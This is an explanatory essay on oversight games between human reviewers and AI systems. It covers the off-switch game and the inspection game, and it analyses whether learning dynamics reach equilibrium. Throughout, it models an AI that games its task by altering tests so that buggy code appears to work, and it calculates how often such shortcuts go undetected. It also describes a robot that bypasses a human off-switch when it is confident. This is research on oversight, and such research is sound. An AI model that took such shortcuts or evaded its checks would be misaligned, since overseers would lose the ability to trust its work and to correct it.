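# Do human overseers and trained AI systems reach the equilibria that oversight games predict?

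## What do oversight games predict?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Over the past decade, AI safety researchers have used it to model how a human overseer and an AI system will behave when the overseer cannot check everything the system does. In these models, called oversight games, the human may check or trust, and the AI system may comply, defer to the human or act on its own. An analyst predicts what the players will do by finding an equilibrium, a pair of behaviours in which neither player would gain by changing only its own.

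Suppose an AI system writes a company's software and one engineer reviews it. The system can fix a bug properly, or it can cheat by altering the test that revealed the bug, so that the program only appears to work. Reading every change closely would take most of the engineer's day. How often the engineer should do so depends on how often the system cheats, but the system has less to gain from cheating the more often the engineer reads closely. In an equilibrium, neither can do better by changing only its own behavior.

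### Best responses and equilibria

In game theory, a game specifies the players, the actions each can take, and the payoff (a number) each receives for every combination of actions. A strategy is a player's rule for choosing an action, and the rule may involve chance. A best response is a strategy that does as well as possible against the other player's strategy. When each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, the pair is a Nash equilibrium. A game can have several equilibria. For example, everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium because nobody gains by switching sides alone, and the same is true of everyone driving on the right.

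Other games have no equilibrium in fixed actions. In rock-paper-scissors, every fixed choice loses to some reply, and the only equilibrium is for both players to pick each option a third of the time. This is a mixed equilibrium, meaning that at least one player randomises. A player who randomises between two actions at equilibrium must expect the same payoff from both, because otherwise the player would drop the worse one. So each player's odds must be the ones that keep the opponent indifferent, which means they depend on the opponent's payoffs and not on the player's own.

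### Drawing an oversight game

A game with several moves is traditionally drawn as a tree. Play starts at the root, each branch is a possible move, and the payoffs are at the tips. A dotted line joins points that a player cannot tell apart. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001; journal version, 2003) proposed a different picture. A multi-agent influence diagram, or MAID, has one node for each variable instead of one for each point in the play. Chance nodes represent facts that nobody chooses, decision nodes represent choices, and utility nodes represent payoffs. Each decision and utility node belongs to a particular player. An arrow into a chance or utility node means that its value depends on the variable at the arrow's tail. An arrow into a decision node means that the player knows that variable when choosing. Once each decision node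 has a rule giving the probability of each action for everything the player might have seen, the diagram becomes an ordinary Bayesian network, and each player's expected payoff can be calculated.

A multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) shows some features of a game more clearly than a game tree does. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a firm whose hiring algorithm must judge an applicant who is by nature either hard-working or lazy. The applicant knows which, and decides whether to go to university; the algorithm sees only whether the applicant went. In the tree, the algorithm's decision appears at four separate points joined by dotted lines. In the MAID it is a single node, and no arrow runs to it from the applicant's temperament, so a reader can see immediately that the algorithm doesn't observe temperament.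 There is also no arrow from the degree to the firm's payoff, because the firm cares about getting a hard worker and not about the degree itself. A reader of the tree could learn this only by comparing the numbers at its tips.

MAIDs can also be far smaller than game trees. Koller and Milch show this with an example in which landowners build one after another along a new road, each seeing only the plots just before their own. The MAID grows in proportion to the number of owners, while the tree grows exponentially. But a naively drawn MAID can be exponentially larger than the tree when different moves lead to very different continuations.

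Strategic relevance, as Koller and Milch call it, is probably the most useful thing the diagram shows about oversight. One decision relies on another if the player making it needs to know the rule behind the other decision to choose well, and an analyst can test for this using the arrows alone. An overseer who sees what the system has done, and everything else that affects the overseer's payoff, does not need to know the system's rule. The system moves first, so it does need to know how the overseer will react. The analyst can therefore solve the overseer's decision first and then the system's. If neither side sees the other's choice before making its own, each decision relies on the other and the analyst has to solve them together.

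Solving a game in pieces also helps to rule out implausible equilibria. Hammond and colleagues describe two self-driving taxis that choose in turn between an expensive hotel and a cheap one. If the first taxi takes the expensive hotel, the second earns 3 by going to the cheap one and only 2 by following. But in one Nash equilibrium, the second taxi's rule is to go to the expensive hotel regardless, so the first settles for the cheap one. The second taxi loses nothing by having this rule, because the first never goes to the expensive hotel. Subgame perfection removes such empty threats by requiring best responses in every part of the game that can stand alone as a game, including parts that play never reaches. The taxi game has three equilibria in which neither taxi randomizes, and only one of them is subgame perfect.

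Subgame perfection also rules out empty threats by overseers. An engineer might threaten to shut down a system that the whole company depends on if it takes any unapproved action. If the system complies to avoid a shutdown, the engineer never has to act, and the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. But if a shutdown would harm the engineer more than the unapproved action did, the engineer would not carry out the threat. The equilibrium is then not subgame perfect, and a model that relied on it would overstate the system's compliance.

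Hammond and colleagues use a different refinement, trembling-hand perfection, when the decisions depend on each other and no smaller part of the game can be analysed separately. It requires each strategy to remain a best response when the other players make rare mistakes. In their example, two states' security agencies can attack each other or hold back. Both attacking and both holding back are Nash equilibria, but only mutual attack meets this requirement, because holding back is no longer a best response if there is any small chance that the other side attacks by mistake.

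Researchers have since given these diagrams an explicitly causal reading. Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, list the analysis of reward tampering (a system altering its own reward), deception and manipulation among the uses of the causal versions. All of these methods find equilibria or reason about what holds at them. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, explicitly assume that the players settle on some rational outcome, such as a Nash equilibrium, and then ask what is true of every such outcome.

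### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the first oversight game of this kind. A robot is considering an action but is unsure how much it is worth to the human it serves. The robot can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot and the human receive the same payoff and differ only in what they know. The game's multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) has a chance node for the worth of the action, with an arrow to the human's decision but none to the robot's.

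Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60% chance of being worth 4 and a 40% chance of being worth −4. Acting at once is worth 0.8 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the human always judges correctly, deferring to them is worth 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 on average, because they will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a robot facing a rational human never loses by deferring, and strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

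Both conditions matter. If the human errs with probability e, waiting in the example is worth 2.4 − 4e, and the robot does better by acting once e exceeds 40%. A robot that is certain the action is worth 4 should bypass any human who errs at all. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence and remark that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch.

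Their theorem takes the human's policy as given and finds only the robot's best response. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later recast the problem as a standard game in which nature moves first and draws the payoffs. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, put two AI agents under one human and call the game corrigible, meaning open to human correction, when its single Nash equilibrium has both agents deferring. In some of their games, an agent defers more often as the human becomes less rational, which they call counterintuitive. They also assume a fixed human strategy and leave learning to future work, so their definition does not cover agents that have not reached the equilibrium. In Overman and Bayati's Oversight Game and in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*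 (2026), the human also has a choice. The system acts or asks while the human trusts or oversees.

### The inspection game

The off-switch game is cooperative because the human and the AI share payoffs. But much of the worry about oversight concerns systems whose training has rewarded something the overseer does not want. The natural model for that case is the inspection game, which is older than AI safety. In it, one party would like to break a rule and the other would like to avoid spending resources on inspection. Here the overseer checks or trusts, the AI system complies or takes a shortcut, and neither sees the other's choice first. Each cell lists the overseer's payoff first and the AI's second.

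| | AI complies | AI takes a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| **Overseer checks** | −1, 0 | −1, −3 |
| **Overseer trusts** | 0, 0 | −5, +1 |

The overseer loses 1 by checking, whatever the check finds. By trusting, it loses nothing if the system has complied and 5 if it has not. The system gains 1 from a shortcut that goes unchecked and loses 3 from one that a check exposes. These payoffs don't presume that the system wants anything. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) study a close relative of this game with trained models in both roles. They say that a model has an incentive towards a behaviour only in the sense that the training signal makes the behaviour more likely. The AI's payoffs in the table can be read the same way.

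No pair of fixed actions is an equilibrium. If the AI complies, the overseer does better to trust, but if the overseer trusts, the AI does better to take the shortcut. If the AI takes the shortcut, the overseer does better to check, and if the overseer checks, the AI does better to comply. One side also cannot randomise while the other plays a fixed action, because each fixed action has a single best reply. Both must therefore randomise, which requires each to be indifferent between its two actions.

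Let q be the probability that the AI takes a shortcut. Checking gives the overseer −1 and trusting gives −5q on average, and the two are equal when q = 1/5. Let c be the probability that the overseer checks. Complying gives the AI 0, and a shortcut gives (1 − c) × 1 − c × 3 = 1 − 4c on average, which is zero when c = 1/4. In the only equilibrium, therefore, the overseer checks 25% of the time and the AI takes shortcuts 20% of the time. The AI takes a shortcut that the overseer doesn't check in 0.2 × 0.75 = 15% of tasks. The expected payoffs are −1 for the overseer and 0 for the AI.

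At equilibrium the overseer gets −1, no better than if it checked everything, because the system's shortcuts cancel out what the overseer gains by checking less. If the overseer trusted and the AI complied, the overseer would get 0 and the AI would be no worse off, but that outcome is not an equilibrium. Equilibrium refinements don't change the prediction, since the game has no proper subgames and each side already uses both actions in its only equilibrium.

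*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) derives general formulas for the rates of crime and inspection in a game between citizens, who may commit crimes, and inspectors, who may inspect them. The crime rate is k/r, where k is the cost of an inspection and r is the reward for catching an offender. The inspection rate is g/p, where g is the gain from the crime and p is the punishment. In the oversight version, k is 1 and r is 5, because a timely check averts a loss of 5. There, g is 1 and p is 4, because exposure turns a gain of 1 into a loss of 3.

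Surprisingly, the size of the AI's penalty does not affect how often it takes shortcuts at equilibrium, which is the best-known result about this game. If the penalty for an exposed shortcut rises from 3 to 7, a shortcut is worth 1 − 8c to the AI, where c is the checking rate. This is zero at c = 1/8, so checking halves from 25% to 12.5%. The overseer's payoffs have not changed, so the overseer is still indifferent only when the AI takes shortcuts 20% of the time, and the shortcut rate stays at 20%. With fewer checks, more of those shortcuts go unnoticed.

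| Change to the game | Checks | Shortcuts | Undetected shortcuts | Overseer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 20% | 15% | −1 |
| Penalty raised from 3 to 7 | 12.5% | 20% | 17.5% | −1 |
| Cost of a check cut from 1 to 0.5 | 25% | 10% | 7.5% | −0.5 |
| Loss from a missed shortcut raised from 5 to 10 | 25% | 10% | 7.5% | −1 |

On this account, an overseer who wants fewer shortcuts should make checking easier rather than change the penalty. The political scientist George Tsebelis made the result famous around 1990, in papers such as "Penalty has no impact on crime". He called the mistake of expecting harsher penalties to reduce crime the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, because it treats a reacting opponent as something that doesn't react, like the weather. Others found further surprising results, as in Andreozzi's *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime. Another Surprising Result from the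 Inspection Game* (2004). Agarwal and colleagues apply Tsebelis's point to AI training, where a stronger penalty for misbehaviour also weakens the auditor's incentive to audit. Their formula adds a term for the auditor's extra loss from auditing an answer that turns out to be fine. With the numbers used here, setting that loss at 1 would raise the rate of shortcuts from a fifth to a third.

The penalty result assumes that the overseer cannot commit publicly to a checking rate and that the penalty does not affect the overseer's own payoff. An actual overseer might not meet these assumptions. If it could commit, it would be playing a different game, in which a heavier penalty does let it deter shortcuts with less checking. Alternatively, suppose that imposing the heavier penalty lowers the overseer's payoff by 1 each time, perhaps because an offending system has to be retrained. Then checking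 yields −1 − q and trusting yields −5q, so the AI's shortcut rate, q, rises to 25%.

But the most important assumption is that both sides have reached the equilibrium. If a company rule fixes checks at 25% and the overseer follows it out of habit, then with the penalty at 7, a shortcut is worth 1 − 8 × 0.25 = −1 to the AI, and a system that adapts to this will stop taking shortcuts. The same change in penalty has no effect on shortcuts if the overseer adapts fully, and eliminates them if the overseer does not adapt. Anyone using the model for advice needs to know which case is closer to the truth, and this can't be derived from the model.

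### Why expect an equilibrium at all?

At an equilibrium, neither player has a reason to change strategy if the other doesn't. The definition doesn't cover how the players got there. The penalty result comes from comparing two equilibria and assuming that play moves from one to the other. The calculation doesn't model the steps that might connect them, such as the AI behaving better for a while, the overseer noticing and relaxing, and the AI gradually returning to shortcuts. Game theorists have three main kinds of reason for assuming that play reaches an equilibrium: the players may reason their way to it, they may learn it, or some process of selection may eliminate the alternatives.

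Players' ability to reason is only weak support for predicting that they will reach equilibrium. *Learning and Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine 2009) points out that rational players need not play a Nash equilibrium, even when each knows that the other is rational, knows that the other knows it, and so on. Each must also correctly predict what the other will do, which rationality does not guarantee. Mailath (1997), in *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?*, writes that the best argument from reasoning alone assumes that all players know each player's guesses about the others, which he considers hardly better than assuming the equilibrium itself. Reasoning gives especially weak support in the inspection game. An AI that expects checks 25% of the time has an expected payoff of 0 whether it complies or cheats, so its own payoffs give it no reason to stick to the predicted 20%.

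A busy reviewer does not solve equations to find the equilibrium. A capable AI system could solve the game instantly if it were given the payoff table, but neither side has that table. The system would need to know how much a missed shortcut harms the overseer and what the overseer expects the system to do. The overseer would need to know what the system expects of the overseer, as well as the system's payoffs, which training shaped in ways that are hard to observe. Greater intelligence on either side would not obviously supply this information.

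Mailath judges learning the best available justification for equilibrium, and Fudenberg and Levine (2016), in *Whither Game Theory?*, report that most economists now think of equilibrium as the product of learning, imitation or evolution. Their example is rush-hour traffic. Commuters don't work out everyone else's rational route, but by trial and error they spread out until hardly anyone could save time by switching. In the laboratory, people's first attempts at a game rarely look like an equilibrium, but in many games they move towards one with repetition and feedback.

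A learning account could apply to both parties in an oversight game, though imperfectly. Training is a form of learning, and Agarwal and colleagues note that models shift their behaviour gradually under feedback instead of jumping to a best response. That learning stops once the developer freezes the model's weights, and it resumes only with a new round of training. The overseer keeps learning, but from little evidence. At the equilibrium, the overseer checks 25 of every 100 tasks and catches 5 shortcuts, while 15 others go undetected.

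A learner with little evidence can also keep a mistaken belief. Fudenberg and Levine describe a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each player's beliefs fit everything that player observes but may be wrong about what has never been tried. They suggest that the US Federal Reserve was in one during the 1960s, when it kept inflation high because it mistakenly believed that low inflation would bring unemployment, and so never saw the evidence that would have corrected it. A reviewer who has stopped reading the code because the program seems to work may be in a similar position, at least if the harm from shortcuts takes a long time to appear.

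Selection requires the least from the players. In the evolutionary models that Mailath surveys, nobody understands the game. Successful behaviour spreads because others copy it or because the unsuccessful drop out, and in a range of settings the population eventually reaches a Nash equilibrium. The "20%" then means that one member of the population in five always takes the shortcut, and nobody randomises. Something like this happens when a developer keeps the model versions that score well and discards the rest, or when firms copy each other's review procedures. However, the process is slow, and the game may change before it finishes, since each new model can alter the payoffs from taking shortcuts and from checking. Selection also gives little support to backward induction, the reasoning behind subgame perfection, because an overseer's empty threat can survive indefinitely if no system ever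 tests it.

The case for expecting a trained model and a busy human to reach equilibrium rests mostly on learning, with some help from selection between one model and the next. Whether learning leads to equilibrium depends on the game and on how the players learn. In the inspection game, it may not lead there. In the simplest models of adaptation that Ishikawa and Fontanari study, the rates of checking and cheating circle the equilibrium without settling on it.

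## Why do two learners circle around an equilibrium?

In the inspection game, the best responses form a loop: trust invites shortcuts, shortcuts invite checks, checks bring compliance, and compliance brings back trust.

If the two sides took turns switching to their best responses, play would cycle through the four cells of the payoff table forever. With equal time in each cell, the overseer would average (0 − 5 − 1 − 1)/4 = −1.75, which is worse than the −1 it would get by checking everything. Most learning rules adjust more gradually and do better on average, but many of them still cycle.

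### Best responses to the whole record

In fictitious play, each player tracks how often the opponent has taken each action so far and plays a best response to those frequencies. In this game, the overseer checks whenever the AI has taken shortcuts on more than 20% of past tasks, and the AI takes a shortcut whenever the overseer has checked fewer than 25% of them. As the record grows, each new task changes these percentages less, so each phase of trusting or checking tends to last longer than the one before.

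Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the tallies approach an equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, ran the rule on matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. After 20,000 rounds each player had shown heads 50.25% of the time, against an equilibrium value of 50%. But in each round both players chose their action without randomizing, so an opponent who knew that action could have won every time.

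In time-average convergence, the average of past play approaches the equilibrium while current play keeps moving. Last-iterate convergence is stronger because it requires the current strategies themselves to approach the equilibrium. An overseer faces the AI system's current strategy, not the average of its past strategies.

### The loop in the inspection game

Replicator dynamics come from evolutionary biology. An action's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the player's average payoff. Let t be the probability that the overseer trusts and s the probability that the AI takes a shortcut. Trusting earns −5s and checking earns −1, so trusting beats the overseer's average by (1 − t)(1 − 5s). A shortcut beats the AI's average by (1 − s)(4t − 3). Writing t′ and s′ for the rates of change, and assuming that both sides adapt equally fast,

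t′ = t(1 − t)(1 − 5s)

s′ = s(1 − s)(4t − 3).

Now consider the quantity

H = −3 ln t − ln(1 − t) − ln s − 4 ln(1 − s).

As t changes, H changes at the rate (4t − 3)/(t(1 − t)) × t′, which is (4t − 3)(1 − 5s). As s changes, H changes at the rate (5s − 1)/(s(1 − s)) × s′, which is −(1 − 5s)(4t − 3). The two rates cancel, so H stays constant. H is lowest at the equilibrium, where it is about 4.75, and rises without limit towards the edges, where one action disappears. Play therefore stays on a closed curve around the equilibrium. Ishikawa and Fontanari derive a constant of the same form for their game of citizens and inspectors.

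If both sides start at 50%, H = 9 ln 2, or about 6.24. The shortcut rate stops changing when t = 3/4, so that is where it reaches its highest and lowest values. Substituting t = 3/4 into H gives s(1 − s)⁴ = 1/54, whose two solutions are about 2% and 58%. The same method gives the highest and lowest values of trust.

| Point on the loop | Checks | Shortcuts | Undetected shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
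| Most checking | 67% | 20% | 7% |
| Fewest shortcuts | 25% | 2% | 1.5% |
| Most trust | 3% | 20% | 19% |
| Most shortcuts | 25% | 58% | 43% |
| Average over the loop | 25% | 20% | 15% |

Two rows have the equilibrium checking rate of 25%, but their shortcut rates are 2% and 58%. When the equations are integrated numerically, the AI takes shortcuts on fewer than 5% of tasks for about a third of each loop and on more than 40% for about a fifth of it. An auditor who sampled the system at a random moment could easily conclude either that the AI rarely takes shortcuts or that it often does.

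### Why the averages still match

A short proof shows that the averages in the last row are exactly the equilibrium values. Under these dynamics, ln(s/(1 − s)) changes at the rate 4t − 3. After one full loop, s is back where it started, so the changes sum to zero. The average of 4t − 3 over the loop is therefore zero, and the average of t is 3/4. In the same way, ln(t/(1 − t)) changes at the rate 1 − 5s, so the average of s is 1/5.

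The average rate of undetected shortcuts, ts, must be calculated separately because the average of a product does not generally equal the product of the averages. The logarithm of s changes at the rate (1 − s)(4t − 3), which expands to 4t − 3 + 3s − 4ts. This rate also averages to zero over a loop. Substituting the averages of t and s gives 0.6 − 4 × (average of ts) = 0, so undetected shortcuts average 15%, as at equilibrium. Average payoffs also equal their equilibrium values, −1 for the overseer and 0 for the AI.

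Records that cover many loops would therefore match the equilibrium on all of these figures, even if play never came near it. This match depends on stable payoffs. In *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games*, Fiez, Sim and colleagues (2021) study games whose payoffs rise and fall on a schedule while the equilibrium stays the same. Play still cycles, but the average strategies can differ from the equilibrium. The same might happen with an overseer whose checks cost more at the end of each quarter.

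Because play loops, a heavier penalty can make the shortcut rate swing more widely even though it leaves the average unchanged. Suppose play is at the old equilibrium when the AI's penalty rises from 3 to 7. Under replicator dynamics, play then loops around the new equilibrium without ever reaching it, and the shortcut rate swings between about 8% and 38% while still averaging 20%. If both sides instead start at 50%, the heavier penalty raises the peak from 58% to 76%. Ishikawa and Fontanari find the same pattern, and note that raising the penalty is about the worst choice for a policymaker who wants to limit the largest crime wave.

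### Cycling beyond the replicator

*Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) shows that these loops occur under a large family of learning rules called follow-the-regularised-leader. Each player adds up what each action would have earned so far and favours the leading action, while a penalty term, the regulariser, stops the player from putting all its weight on the leader. The family includes replicator dynamics, the rule borrowed from biology, and a continuous form of gradient learning.

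Their theorem concerns two-player zero-sum games with an equilibrium in which both players use all their actions. From almost every starting point, play returns arbitrarily close to where it began infinitely often, so it never settles down. This property is called Poincaré recurrence, and it holds even if the two players use different regularisers.

The proof has two parts, both visible in the inspection game. First, the overseer's log-odds, ln(t/(1 − t)), change at a rate that depends only on the AI's behaviour, and the AI's log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)), change at a rate that depends only on the overseer's. In these coordinates, a set of possible starting points can stretch and bend as it moves, but its area stays the same, so it cannot collapse onto the equilibrium. Second, a constant like H keeps play from drifting to the edges. Henri Poincaré proved in 1890 that a system which preserves volume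 and stays within bounds must, from almost every starting point, keep returning close to where it started.

The inspection game is not zero-sum, since the payoffs in its cells add up to −1, −4 or 0. But a learner of this kind responds only to differences between the payoffs of its own actions. Adding a term that depends only on the other side's action therefore doesn't affect it, and multiplying its payoffs by a positive number changes only how fast it learns. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) defines rescaled zero-sum games on this basis. In the inspection game, an overseer that trusts instead of checking gains 1 if the AI complies and loses 4 if the AI takes a shortcut. An AI that takes a shortcut instead of complying gains 1 if the overseer trusts it and loses 3 if the overseer checks. If the AI's payoffs are multiplied by 5/4, these differences match those of the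 following zero-sum game.

| Overseer's payoff (the AI's is its negative) | AI complies | AI takes a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| **Overseer checks** | −1 | 2.75 |
| **Overseer trusts** | 0 | −1.25 |

Learners that never settle can still do well by a common standard, low regret. Regret is the gap between what a player earned and what the best fixed action would have earned in hindsight. Every rule in the family is a no-regret rule in continuous time, meaning that average regret shrinks to zero. In general, no-regret play averages out to a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play from which no player would gain by committing beforehand to one fixed action. Mertikopoulos and colleagues point out that low regret doesn't show whether a system settles or cycles.

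### Real learners take steps

A developer updates a model in steps and an overseer revises a review policy occasionally, so their learning can be modeled with multiplicative weights, the discrete version of the replicator equation. Each step multiplies the odds of trusting by e^(h(1 − 5s)) and the odds of a shortcut by e^(h(4t − 3)), where h is the step size, s is the probability of a shortcut, and t is the probability of trusting.

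Small steps follow the loop closely for a while, but each step runs along a tangent to the loop, and a tangent to a closed convex curve lies outside it, so play drifts outward. Cheung proves in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* that the replicator's constant never falls under these updates and eventually grows past any bound, so that play ends up near the edges for any fixed step size up to a quarter. In the inspection game with a step size of 0.1, one circuit takes about 100 steps, and a rough calculation puts the next peak in the shortcut rate at about 65%, up from 58%. Smaller steps slow the growth without stopping it. Bailey and Piliouras (2018) reach the same conclusion in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* for a wider family of rules, including when the players use different step sizes or gradually reduce them.

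When an action's probability is close to zero, the action can seem to have disappeared even though it will return. Cheung shows that in a zero-sum game whose only equilibrium uses every action, if the learning steps are small enough, at least two of the action probabilities repeatedly fall below any given threshold and then rise back above a fixed level. If the shortcut rate behaved this way, a long period without shortcuts would be one phase of the cycle, and the rate would later rise again.

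Simultaneous gradient steps, the simplest model of how neural networks learn, also spiral outward. At each step, both players move their probabilities in the direction that raises their own payoffs, so t increases by h(1 − 5s) and s by h(4t − 3). Let x = t − 3/4 and y = s − 1/5 be the distances from equilibrium. One step multiplies 4x² + 5y² by exactly 1 + 20h². With a step size of h = 0.01, the distance from equilibrium grows by about 0.1% per step and doubles in about 700 steps. This growth continues until a probability reaches 0 or 1.

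In *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, Bailey and Piliouras (2019) study players who each add up their past payoffs and convert the total into a strategy. In games with two actions each, play eventually reaches a point after which, at every step, at least one player chooses a single action with certainty instead of mixing. Yet average play still converges to the exact equilibrium, and total regret grows only with the square root of the number of steps. Average play can therefore approach a mixed equilibrium even when current play is about as far from it as possible.

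In small populations, chance may end the cycle. Ishikawa and Fontanari simulate 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors who copy more successful peers. Random fluctuations move play away from the cycle until one action dies out, and imitation cannot bring it back. Crime nearly always dies out when the penalty is very large or only just exceeds the gain from crime, and is most likely to take over when the penalty is between those levels. The penalty has no such effect in the equilibrium calculation. This result would carry over to a trained model only if the model could permanently lose the capacity for shortcuts, which seems doubtful because each new round of training can bring them back.

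### Can the spiral be turned inward?

Several changes to the learning rules make current play converge. The simplest is for each learner to play the average of its past play. Garrido-Merchán describes a method that trains a second network to imitate an agent's own past play, and this second network approaches equilibrium. An overseer could similarly check at its long-run average rate. But Zhang and Stella (2026), in *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks*, object that old data mislead when the game changes, as the inspection game probably would with each new model.

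Another fix is for each player to look ahead. Each player works out where both would be after an ordinary step, finds its best direction from there, and moves in that direction from its present position. In the inspection game this multiplies 4x² + 5y² by 1 − 20h² + 400h⁴, so with h = 0.01 the distance shrinks by about 0.1% per step instead of growing by that much. Optimistic methods get nearly the same effect by counting the latest payoff difference twice and subtracting the previous one. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *Last-Iterate Convergence*, proved that an optimistic form of multiplicative weights converges in zero-sum games.

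A manager who responds to the trend in shortcuts as well as the level is doing something like this, but the method amplifies noise. Suppose the true shortcut rate is 20% and the overseer estimates it from 25 checks. The standard error is 8 percentage points. Doubling the new estimate and subtracting the last one raises the standard error to about 18 points, nearly as large as the rate itself. Zhang and Stella note that the guarantees for optimistic methods typically assume accurate feedback. An AI system could also try to steady play by allowing for the overseer's next adjustment. In Garrido-Merchán's simplest example, one such learner is enough to turn the spiral inward, but there is no general guarantee, and the system would have to know how the overseer learns.

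Zhang and Stella propose reviving the Brown–von Neumann–Nash (BNN) dynamics, a model from evolutionary game theory. Each player shifts probability towards any action that has a higher payoff than its current average, in proportion to the excess, whether or not it has been using that action. When shortcuts are below 20%, trust grows at the rate (1 − t)²(1 − 5s), compared with t(1 − t)(1 − 5s) under the replicator. An overseer who already trusts 95% of the time moves towards complete trust at a nineteenth of the replicator's speed. When shortcuts exceed 20%, the same overseer backs away 19 times as fast as under the replicator. Because players approach extremes slowly and leave them quickly, the loop becomes an inward spiral. Zhang and Stella prove last-iterate convergence in zero-sum games if the steps shrink suitably over time. With noisy payoffs, play settles in a region around the equilibrium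 whose size depends on the noise.

The rule makes the overseer slow to trust fully and quick to return to checking, much like a careful reviewer. But it also requires each side to know what every action would currently earn, and an overseer who mostly trusts cannot know this. The overseer has the least evidence at the loop's point of greatest trust, when it most needs to react quickly. At that point, it checks 3% of tasks and the AI cheats on 20%, so the overseer catches about one shortcut in every 200 tasks.

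People who copy each other may need less information. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that in games with this kind of cycle, imitation stabilises the equilibrium if each imitator observes at least two others instead of one. Reviewers do compare notes with colleagues, but the model assumes that both populations learn this way, and the AI side may be a single system.

### Damping by one side

The most feasible fix for a human overseer seems to be regularisation, a constant pull towards a default strategy. A common form adds a bonus for randomness (entropy) to a player's payoff, which pulls the player towards choosing all actions equally often. Play then settles at a quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better actions more often but not always. As the bonus shrinks, this point approaches the Nash equilibrium. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (So and Ma,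 2025) proves a related result for players who move gradually towards a smoothed best response. If they start near a mixed equilibrium as stable as this one, small enough steps bring them as close to it as desired.

In the inspection game, damping one side is enough to stop the cycling. The next table shows where play comes to rest under the replicator equations with an added entropy bonus of weight 0.5.

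| Who has the pull | Checks | Shortcuts | Undetected shortcuts | Overseer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (averages over a loop) | 25% | 20% | 15% | −1 |
| AI only | 42% | 20% | 12% | −1 |
| Overseer only | 25% | 9% | 7% | −0.59 |
| Both | 44% | 18% | 10% | −0.94 |

The overseer does best when only it has the pull. It keeps checking 25% of the time even though, with shortcuts at 9%, trusting everything would give it a slightly higher payoff in the short run. The AI adapts to this continued checking by taking fewer shortcuts. None of the three damped outcomes is a Nash equilibrium of the original game, so an analyst who assumed a Nash equilibrium would get the checking rate, the shortcut rate, or both wrong.

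So and Ma's result leaves out the part of each player's payoff that only the other player can affect, so it doesn't show that the undamped equilibrium is good for the players jointly, although the paper's title might suggest this. When the full payoffs are counted, an overseer who always trusted and an AI that took shortcuts 10% of the time would get −0.5 and 0.1, which is better for both than the equilibrium's −1 and 0. The learning rules here don't lead to that outcome because each player ignores the harm its behaviour does to the other.

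Zhang and Stella object that someone must choose the strength of regularisation, which is hard when the payoffs are unknown or changing. In the inspection game, if only the overseer is regularised, a weight above about 0.9 drives shortcuts towards zero and leaves the overseer checking more than it needs to, while with a very small weight the cycling dies down slowly. To get some of the benefit, an overseer would not need exact figures, only a default checking rate and the discipline to stay near it through months when checks find almost nothing.

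## Can any learning rule reach equilibrium in every game?

An overseer rarely knows the exact payoffs of the game it is playing. If some learning rule reached equilibrium in every game, the overseer could follow it without knowing the payoffs. But *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) points out that seventy years of searching have produced no practical rule of this kind. Researchers have found rules that reach equilibrium in particular classes of games, and have proved that certain kinds of rule cannot do so in every game.

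### Where learning works

Convergence is easiest to prove in potential games, where the change in a single function gives any player's gain from changing strategy alone. The off-switch game is an example, because the robot and the human receive the same payoff, which serves as that function. The function rises whenever one player switches to a better action. With finitely many actions it cannot rise forever, so the switching must stop, and it can stop only at a Nash equilibrium, which makes this last-iterate convergence.

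The argument assumes that players switch one at a time. In *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (2012), Viossat and Zapechelnyuk describe two players who earn something only if they choose the same option. They start on different options, and each plays a best response to the other's past choices. They always switch at the same moment, so they never match and earn nothing, even though the frequencies of their choices approach a mixed equilibrium.

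In two-player zero-sum games, the average play of any two no-regret learners approaches equilibrium. The same is true in rescaled zero-sum games such as the inspection game. Fictitious play also brings the averages to equilibrium when one player has two actions and the other has any number, as long as there are no ties in the payoffs. An overseer who can only check or trust has two actions, so this result can apply even if the AI has hundreds of ways to cut corners.

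When two players have three actions each, fictitious play can fail to reach equilibrium, even on average. In a game that Lloyd Shapley published in 1964, one player earns 1 in three of the nine cells, the other earns 1 in three more, and neither earns anything in the rest. The only equilibrium is for both to choose uniformly at random. But in the continuous-time version of fictitious play, the average of past play approaches a six-sided loop from almost every starting point and keeps moving around it. Even an auditor with many years of records from such a game would not find the equilibrium rates by averaging them.

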